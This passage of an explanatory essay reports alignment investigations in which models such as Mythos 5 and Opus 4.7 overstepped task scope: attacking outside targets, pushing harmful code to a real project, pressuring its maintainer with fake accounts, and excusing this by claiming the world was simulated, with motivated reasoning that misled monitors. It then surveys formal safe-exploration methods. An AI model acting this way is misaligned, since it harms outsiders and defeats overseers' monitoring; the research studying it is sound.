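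Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulated, so models may learn to assume that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This prior would be accurate in training but wrong elsewhere. In one training task, Mythos 5 paid with a colleague's card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment. In certain computer-use tasks, the share of episodes in which it excused risky or dishonest acts this way fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. This decline suggests that training did not consistently reward the habit, and Anthropic found no single cause for it.

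### Changing the evidence

The researchers used *resampling* to find out what the models' actions depended on. They took the record of an incident up to a chosen step, edited the evidence in it and had the model continue from there many times. If a harmful action becomes rarer after an edit, the original evidence was probably influencing that action.

| Model | What researchers added | How often the model acted against the outside target |
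|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the machine was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

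For Mythos 5, these figures come from the moment when it was about to commit to its plan. The signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted just as often. In one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". Only the direct statement stopped the original plan, and even then Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

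Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, which depended on whether it thought it had permission.

Beliefs alone don't easily explain the results of another test. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it, even though the reminder was still true. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it.

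Resampling has weaknesses. An edited record may look unnatural, and in longer replays another model has to simulate real systems' replies. The record also still contains the model's earlier misconduct, so a replay may exaggerate how readily the model would begin such an attack. Other language models classified most of the results. Comparisons between edited and unedited replays are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

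### Telling the model that the target is a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026 while testing models that it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

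Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then replayed this run in a simulator (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's record into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

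With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. That sample is too small to rule out a one-in-ten chance of stopping, but it rules out a large effect. A section telling the model not to attack worked much better, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

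In Anthropic's replays, a single direct statement had been enough to stop the original plan. Position may explain the difference. That statement was in the latest output the model had read, whereas the clarifications were spread through a long summary, after which the model took many more turns.

### Belief or indifference?

The expected-cost formula helps separate the two explanations. At one point in the record, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Even if we accept that figure, going ahead makes sense only if the possible harm is less than 20 times the benefit of finishing an exercise. The harm from publishing harmful software that any stranger might install probably exceeds that limit. The model's stated belief therefore justifies its action only if the model also gave the harm very little weight.

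As with the timid mice, the same choice can come from a belief or from an attitude to risk. A direct test would vary the size of the possible harm while keeping the evidence that the situation is real the same. An agent that weighs harm by its probability should stop sooner when the possible harm is larger, while an agent that is indifferent to harm should not.

In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, the models often continued the attack without explicitly reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model.

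However, beliefs did matter in some cases. The internal research model backed off in every replay when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real, and in none when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. When its instructions offered an acceptable way to stop, this model also gave up the task within four turns of losing its original target. An agent that cared only about its task would not do that. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

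Anthropic also ran 150 simulated exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors.

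The record of these exercises does not show whether the belief caused the harm, because a model that had already settled on the attack and then looked for an excuse would leave the same one. The environment was also in fact simulated. Comparing models is more informative. The newer models were less likely to decide that the situation was fake. They were also less likely to do harm once they had decided it, so the belief alone does not explain the harm.

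In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues also found no simple link between believing that nothing is real and taking dangerous actions. Mythos 5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that its results were fabricated, but tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60%. GPT-6 Astra wrote this in 89% of runs and tried to deliver harmful code in 32%.

Suspecting a test can even make a model behave better, because a model that thinks someone is judging its conduct has a reason to hold back, whereas one that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in an attack. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected a test of their conduct far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to better alignment.

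The simulation belief explains the research model's conduct better than it explains Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 responded to direct statements and prohibitions but hardly at all to a rising chance of real harm, which suggests that its problem was mostly recklessness.

### Why stated beliefs are weak evidence

This weighing depends partly on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and those statements were unstable. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one case, it had put the chance at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. It had no new evidence about the target and had learned only that its estimate was hard to reconcile with its plan.

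How often Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm also depended on the circumstances of the question. It did so in 13% of ordinary follow-up answers but in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note. The rate also changed after software condensed Mythos 5's record, once falling to almost zero and once rising to about 40%.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in situations where they frequently attacked. This mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

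The reasons Mythos 5 gave for its belief were often invalid. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Human developers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file should barely change the odds. In about a third of answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern.

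Anthropic also looked for hidden beliefs with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The tool's output indicated a real environment in 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. Anthropic treats this as a weak hint because the tool can invent things.

Stated beliefs can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, but about 50% when given only the actions and their results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

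### Checking for permission

An agent can check whether anyone has authorised an action even if it cannot tell whether its target is real, and this check takes little effort. In replays of key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned in its reasoning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of cases. The early Opus 4.6 never questioned whether it had permission.

Opus 4.7 had the knowledge it needed. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorisation did not cover one.

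An agent can also check whether it could undo an action. In one passage, the internal research model cited reversibility as a reason to go ahead. It argued that using some exposed infrastructure was defensible because doing so was harmless and reversible, and because it would not find the hidden information otherwise. Opus 4.7 recognised only when questioned that it had probably deleted a real user's record. Asking the same questions beforehand could have prevented the deletion.

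## How can designers get useful experiments without dangerous ones?

Opus 4.7 could answer questions about permission correctly, but it rarely raised them itself. A designer who wants an agent to hold back at the right moment has to build that caution into its decision rule, its prior or its training. This is hard to do without producing an agent that never tries anything new.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

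*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible. The agent starts with its most probable model of the world and adds the next most probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

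The threshold β determines how much the agent will try. Suppose a familiar arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent believes there is a 90% chance that a new arm is good and always gives 1, a 6% chance that it is poor and always gives 0.1, and a 4% chance that it is a trap that, once pulled, makes every arm give 0.

| β | Models the agent keeps | Does it try the new arm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Good | Yes |
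| 0.95 | Good, poor | No |
| 0.99 | Good, poor, trap | No |

With a hundred pulls left, a Bayes-optimal agent would expect about 93 from trying the arm and 50 from leaving it alone, so it would accept the 4% risk of ruin. The agent with β = 0.95 no longer considers the trap, but it still refuses because the arm might be poor, in which case one pull would lose it 0.4 and gain it nothing. A worst-case planner therefore turns down harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier work in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

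The agent gets its new experience from a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It hands control to the mentor if this amount exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

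Suppose the agent with β = 0.95 is sure that the mentor would pull the new arm. In 90% of draws the arm is good, so the mentor would earn 1 per step instead of 1/2. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, it falls below this gap 25% of the time, so the agent hands control to the mentor in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of steps. If the mentor then does not pull the new arm, the agent learns that the mentor does not favour it and hands over control less often.

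Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance that the agent hands over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before.

The proof of this safety result uses much the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any event E, it considers a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, the ratio c between this model's probability and the true world's never changes. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the punishing model and expects nothing from causing E. It will choose something else or hand over to the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

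(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this limit at 1% takes a β of 0.9999999. A designer will rarely know either number, but can let the mentor act alone for a long time first, which should raise the probability of the true world. With w = 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

The designer doesn't have to describe E, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognise it. This is a major advantage when nobody can list every possible disaster. But the protection also applies to good events. An agent that prescribes drugs would leave the first use of an excellent drug to its mentor, just as it would with a lethal one.

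The agent can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor takes. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an experiment that might attract an ordinary Bayesian agent. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or only on the number they type at a keyboard. It could find out by seizing the keyboard. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would keep both possibilities in mind and expect little reward from seizing it, because the operators would be unhappy. This argument is informal, unlike the theorems. The theorems give no time limits, and the pessimistic agent can be computed only when its set of models is very simple.

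### Giving the agent more to lose

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) produce similar caution by changing the agent's prior instead of its decision rule. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose.

For example, an agent that expects 0.9 from its usual behaviour might consider a plan that yields either 1 or −L. It accepts the plan only if the chance of getting −L is below 0.1/(1 + L). That limit is 10% when L is 0, 1% when L is 9 and 0.1% when L is 99.

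One or more mentors explore for the agent. They take over at random moments and whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered one. They also prove a rate of learning, which the 2020 paper lacked. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3).

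The agent relies on its mentors less over time, but the decline is slow. With γ = 0.99 and the schedule in the theorem, around the millionth step the agent has a 1% chance, at each step it controls, of handing control to a mentor for about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By the trillionth step, their share falls to about 4%. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens the performance guarantee, because the main terms in the bound on its shortfall grow with the square of L.

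### Asking for help

The agent in Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* asks for help when it can't rule out that an action is a trap. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an adviser behaves in it. As in Thompson sampling, it draws one hypothesis and follows its optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If the adviser would never take that action under even one of them, the agent lets the adviser act instead.

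The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. He doesn't have to know which action is best. Someone who picks at random among the safe actions would qualify, and the agent could eventually do much better than he does.

Watching such an adviser gives the agent evidence it could not safely collect itself. In the two-arm problem with a trap, once the adviser pulls the new arm, the agent can discard every hypothesis in which that arm is a trap, even before seeing the reward.

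Kosoy's bound on the total loss grows as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, to the power 3/4, and the bound on the number of delegations grows roughly as the horizon's fourth root. Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million would raise the bound on delegations only about tenfold. However, both bounds also contain a factor of N^1.5 for N hypotheses, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses.

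Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. The agent therefore has to bring its total added risk close to zero, which is much harder than achieving a low average risk per round.

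The paper's first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose all possible situations lie on a line divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks only a few questions leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over many rounds these risks add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

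The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if similar situations call for similar actions. The second condition means that when the agent takes an action the mentor showed it in one situation and repeats it in another at distance d, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L·d, where L is a constant. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.01, that is half a percentage point.

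The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict the mentor's choice. If the mentor has already chosen the predicted action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The learning method makes few mistakes, and the similarity requirement keeps the harm from each one small, so the total added risk tends to zero as the planned number of rounds increases.

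The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions affect which states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. Over T steps, their limits on the number of questions the agent asks and the reward it loses relative to the mentor both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows the resulting limit on the share of steps on which the agent asks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

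| Dimensions n | One million steps | One billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

The agent becomes self-sufficient in every row, but with a hundred dimensions this has little practical value. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

The mentor only has to show what he would do in the current state. He doesn't have to explain his choice or recognise every dangerous alternative. But the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless.

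The agent must also judge accurately how far a state is from those it knows. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped between those two sizes, an agent that compared spots by size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an unsolved problem in machine learning.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent with no mentor. The agent can either do nothing and get a reward of 0, or follow a policy that works in familiar cases but may be arbitrarily harmful elsewhere. If every case it meets is far from the familiar ones, it has no safe way to find out where the policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret.

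### Expanding from a safe starting point

An agent can start from familiar cases and work outwards to similar ones. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* uses this idea to tune systems such as machines, and SafeOpt is its best-known algorithm.

Suppose an engineer is adjusting a machine that breaks if its safety margin falls below zero. At a setting of 1.0 the margin is 2, and she assumes that it changes by at most 4 for each unit of the setting. Under that assumption, the margin can't fall below zero within half a unit, so every setting from 0.5 to 1.5 is safe. If she tries 1.4 and finds a margin of 3, she can extend the safe range to 2.15. She can keep using test results to find more settings that are safe to try, without a mentor.

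If the margin can in fact fall by 10 per unit, it may be −2 at a setting of 1.4, and her first test may break the machine. Earlier measurements can't rule this out, because the margin may change gradually wherever she has measured it and fall steeply just beyond. If she assumes a limit of 100 per unit to be safe, her first test can move the setting by only 0.02. Even with the correct limit, she can never cross an unsafe range to reach a better setting on the other side.

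SafeOpt replaces the single limit on steepness with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over whole functions. From this prior and the measurements so far, it calculates a range of plausible values at each setting, and it tests only settings where even the lowest plausible value is safe. If the true function is rougher than the designer assumed, these ranges are too narrow, and the algorithm may classify a dangerous setting as safe.

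Plaut and colleagues' algorithm relies on a similar assumption. It doesn't need the value of L as an input, but a larger L still weakens its guarantee.

### Training agents to notice what they don't know

A system trained on many tasks may have no explicit assumption about smoothness that designers can check. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tried to train caution into such agents directly. They distinguish *risk*, where the agent knows the odds, from *ambiguity*, where it does not. Ordinary meta-training produces an agent that treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds.

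The researchers' agents chose between two urns, each holding ten marbles. Drawing a green marble earned 1, a red one lost 1 and a white one earned nothing. The researchers trained 20 networks separately on urns with these colours. Because the networks had all learned the same task, they gave similar estimates for familiar urns. They had no common basis for judging a new colour, so their estimates should differ for urns that contain one.

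Another network, the *meta-policy*, made the final choice. Its only inputs were the average and spread of the 20 estimates for each urn. The researchers trained it on urns that also contained blue marbles, which the 20 networks had not been trained on. Blue marbles were worth -1 in some versions and up to 2 in others. This let the meta-policy learn whether disagreement among the estimates usually meant bad news or good news.

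The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every network. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the 20 estimates varied. Agents whose blue marbles had lost points increasingly chose the other urn, which held only white marbles, while those whose blue marbles had earned points increasingly chose the urn with yellow marbles.

In another experiment, agents could not see what was in the urns and had 20 draws to find out. All began with the urn whose marbles were all the same colour, since one draw was enough to reveal its value. After that, agents with bad experiences of blue marbles mostly avoided the urn with yellow marbles, while those with good experiences drew from it more.

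The same pattern appeared when agents moved around a grid and collected marbles for 80 steps. Agents that had bad experiences with a new colour picked up fewer unfamiliar grey marbles. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

These experiments are good evidence that training can set an agent's attitude to the unfamiliar, at least in simple tasks, but they don't guarantee that the agent will avoid harm. If all 20 networks make the same mistake about a dangerous situation, the meta-policy gets no warning. The meta-policy may also learn the wrong lesson from its training examples, because new things were consistently bad or consistently good in each version, whereas in most real environments some are dangerous and others valuable.

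Grau-Moya and colleagues also made agents risk-averse by training them in an environment where, whenever an outcome was uncertain, results that the agent rated as bad became more likely. At one setting of their formula, an even chance of winning or losing 1 becomes an 88% chance of losing. The resulting caution could equally be described as a pessimistic implicit prior, and Shen and colleagues met the same ambiguity in their mice.

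### Exploring before the task begins

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) give language-model agents a separate period for exploration. The agent first spends a fixed number of steps in an environment without being told its task. It then writes a summary of what it found, which becomes part of its instructions for the task.

To train agents for this, the researchers listed checkpoints for each environment, such as places to reach, objects to find and things the agent can open or use. The reward for an exploration run is the share of checkpoints the agent covers. Training alternates between these runs and ordinary tasks, so the agent also learns to use what it discovers.

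The tests used simulated households, science experiments and a crafting game. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early or kept returning to the same few states. Those trained with the checkpoint reward explored more widely and did better on later tasks. The reward addresses the short horizon that Liu and colleagues suspected in their agents.

The checkpoint reward does not distinguish harmless probes from harmful ones. In an environment with 20 checkpoints, an agent that covers 15 without damaging anything scores 0.75, while one that covers 16 but destroys a file scores 0.80, so training favours the second. This matters little in a text game that restarts each time, but on a company's servers the reward could teach the agent to probe dangerously.

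Separating exploration from the task makes it easier to add restrictions. During the exploration period, a designer could penalise damage or allow only commands that read information. But a penalty works only for harms the designer can detect, and a ban on changing anything rules out some of the most informative experiments. Exploring in a copy of the environment would avoid real damage as long as the agent later recognises when it is no longer in the copy, but Mythos 5's conduct suggests that designers can't safely assume it will. The prompts that counter confirmation bias also steer a model towards informative tests without regard to safety.

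### What each approach has to assume

| Approach | What must be true for it to prevent harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimism | The mentor is safe, and β is high enough for the agent's prior | Impractical to compute |
| Ebtekar and Cohen's handcuffs | The mentors are safe, and the prior includes the true environment | Long dependence on mentors |
| Kosoy's delegation | The adviser avoids traps, and the list of hypotheses includes the truth | Grows quickly with the list |
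| Plaut and colleagues' questions | The mentor is safe, and the agent recognises unfamiliar states | Many questions in complex environments |
| SafeOpt | The starting point is safe, and the function is as smooth as assumed | Cannot cross an unsafe range |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues' training | Disagreement reveals danger, as it did in training | Avoids some valuable novelties |
| Ye and colleagues' exploration period | No available probe can do serious harm | No protection of its own |

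The approaches in the first four rows have the strongest guarantees, and all of them depend on a mentor. They work well where people already know how to act safely, as a surgeon or an experienced driver does. The agent can then rely on the mentor's knowledge to avoid danger, instead of needing a prior that predicts it.

Asking a mentor works less well in a situation that is new to everyone. A mentor who has never seen the untried arm faces the same two-arm problem, and whether he pulls it depends on his own prior. If he underestimates the danger, the agent may follow him into the trap. If he overestimates it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never try the arm either, however valuable it might be. Asking several mentors makes it more likely that one of them will try the arm, which helps if the arm is good but does harm if it is a trap.

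Smaller harms could supply some of the missing evidence. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after a serious but survivable case of food poisoning. Their algorithm cannot learn this way, because it gets feedback only from its mentor. An agent that could learn from small harms would still need some reason to expect that they resemble large ones.
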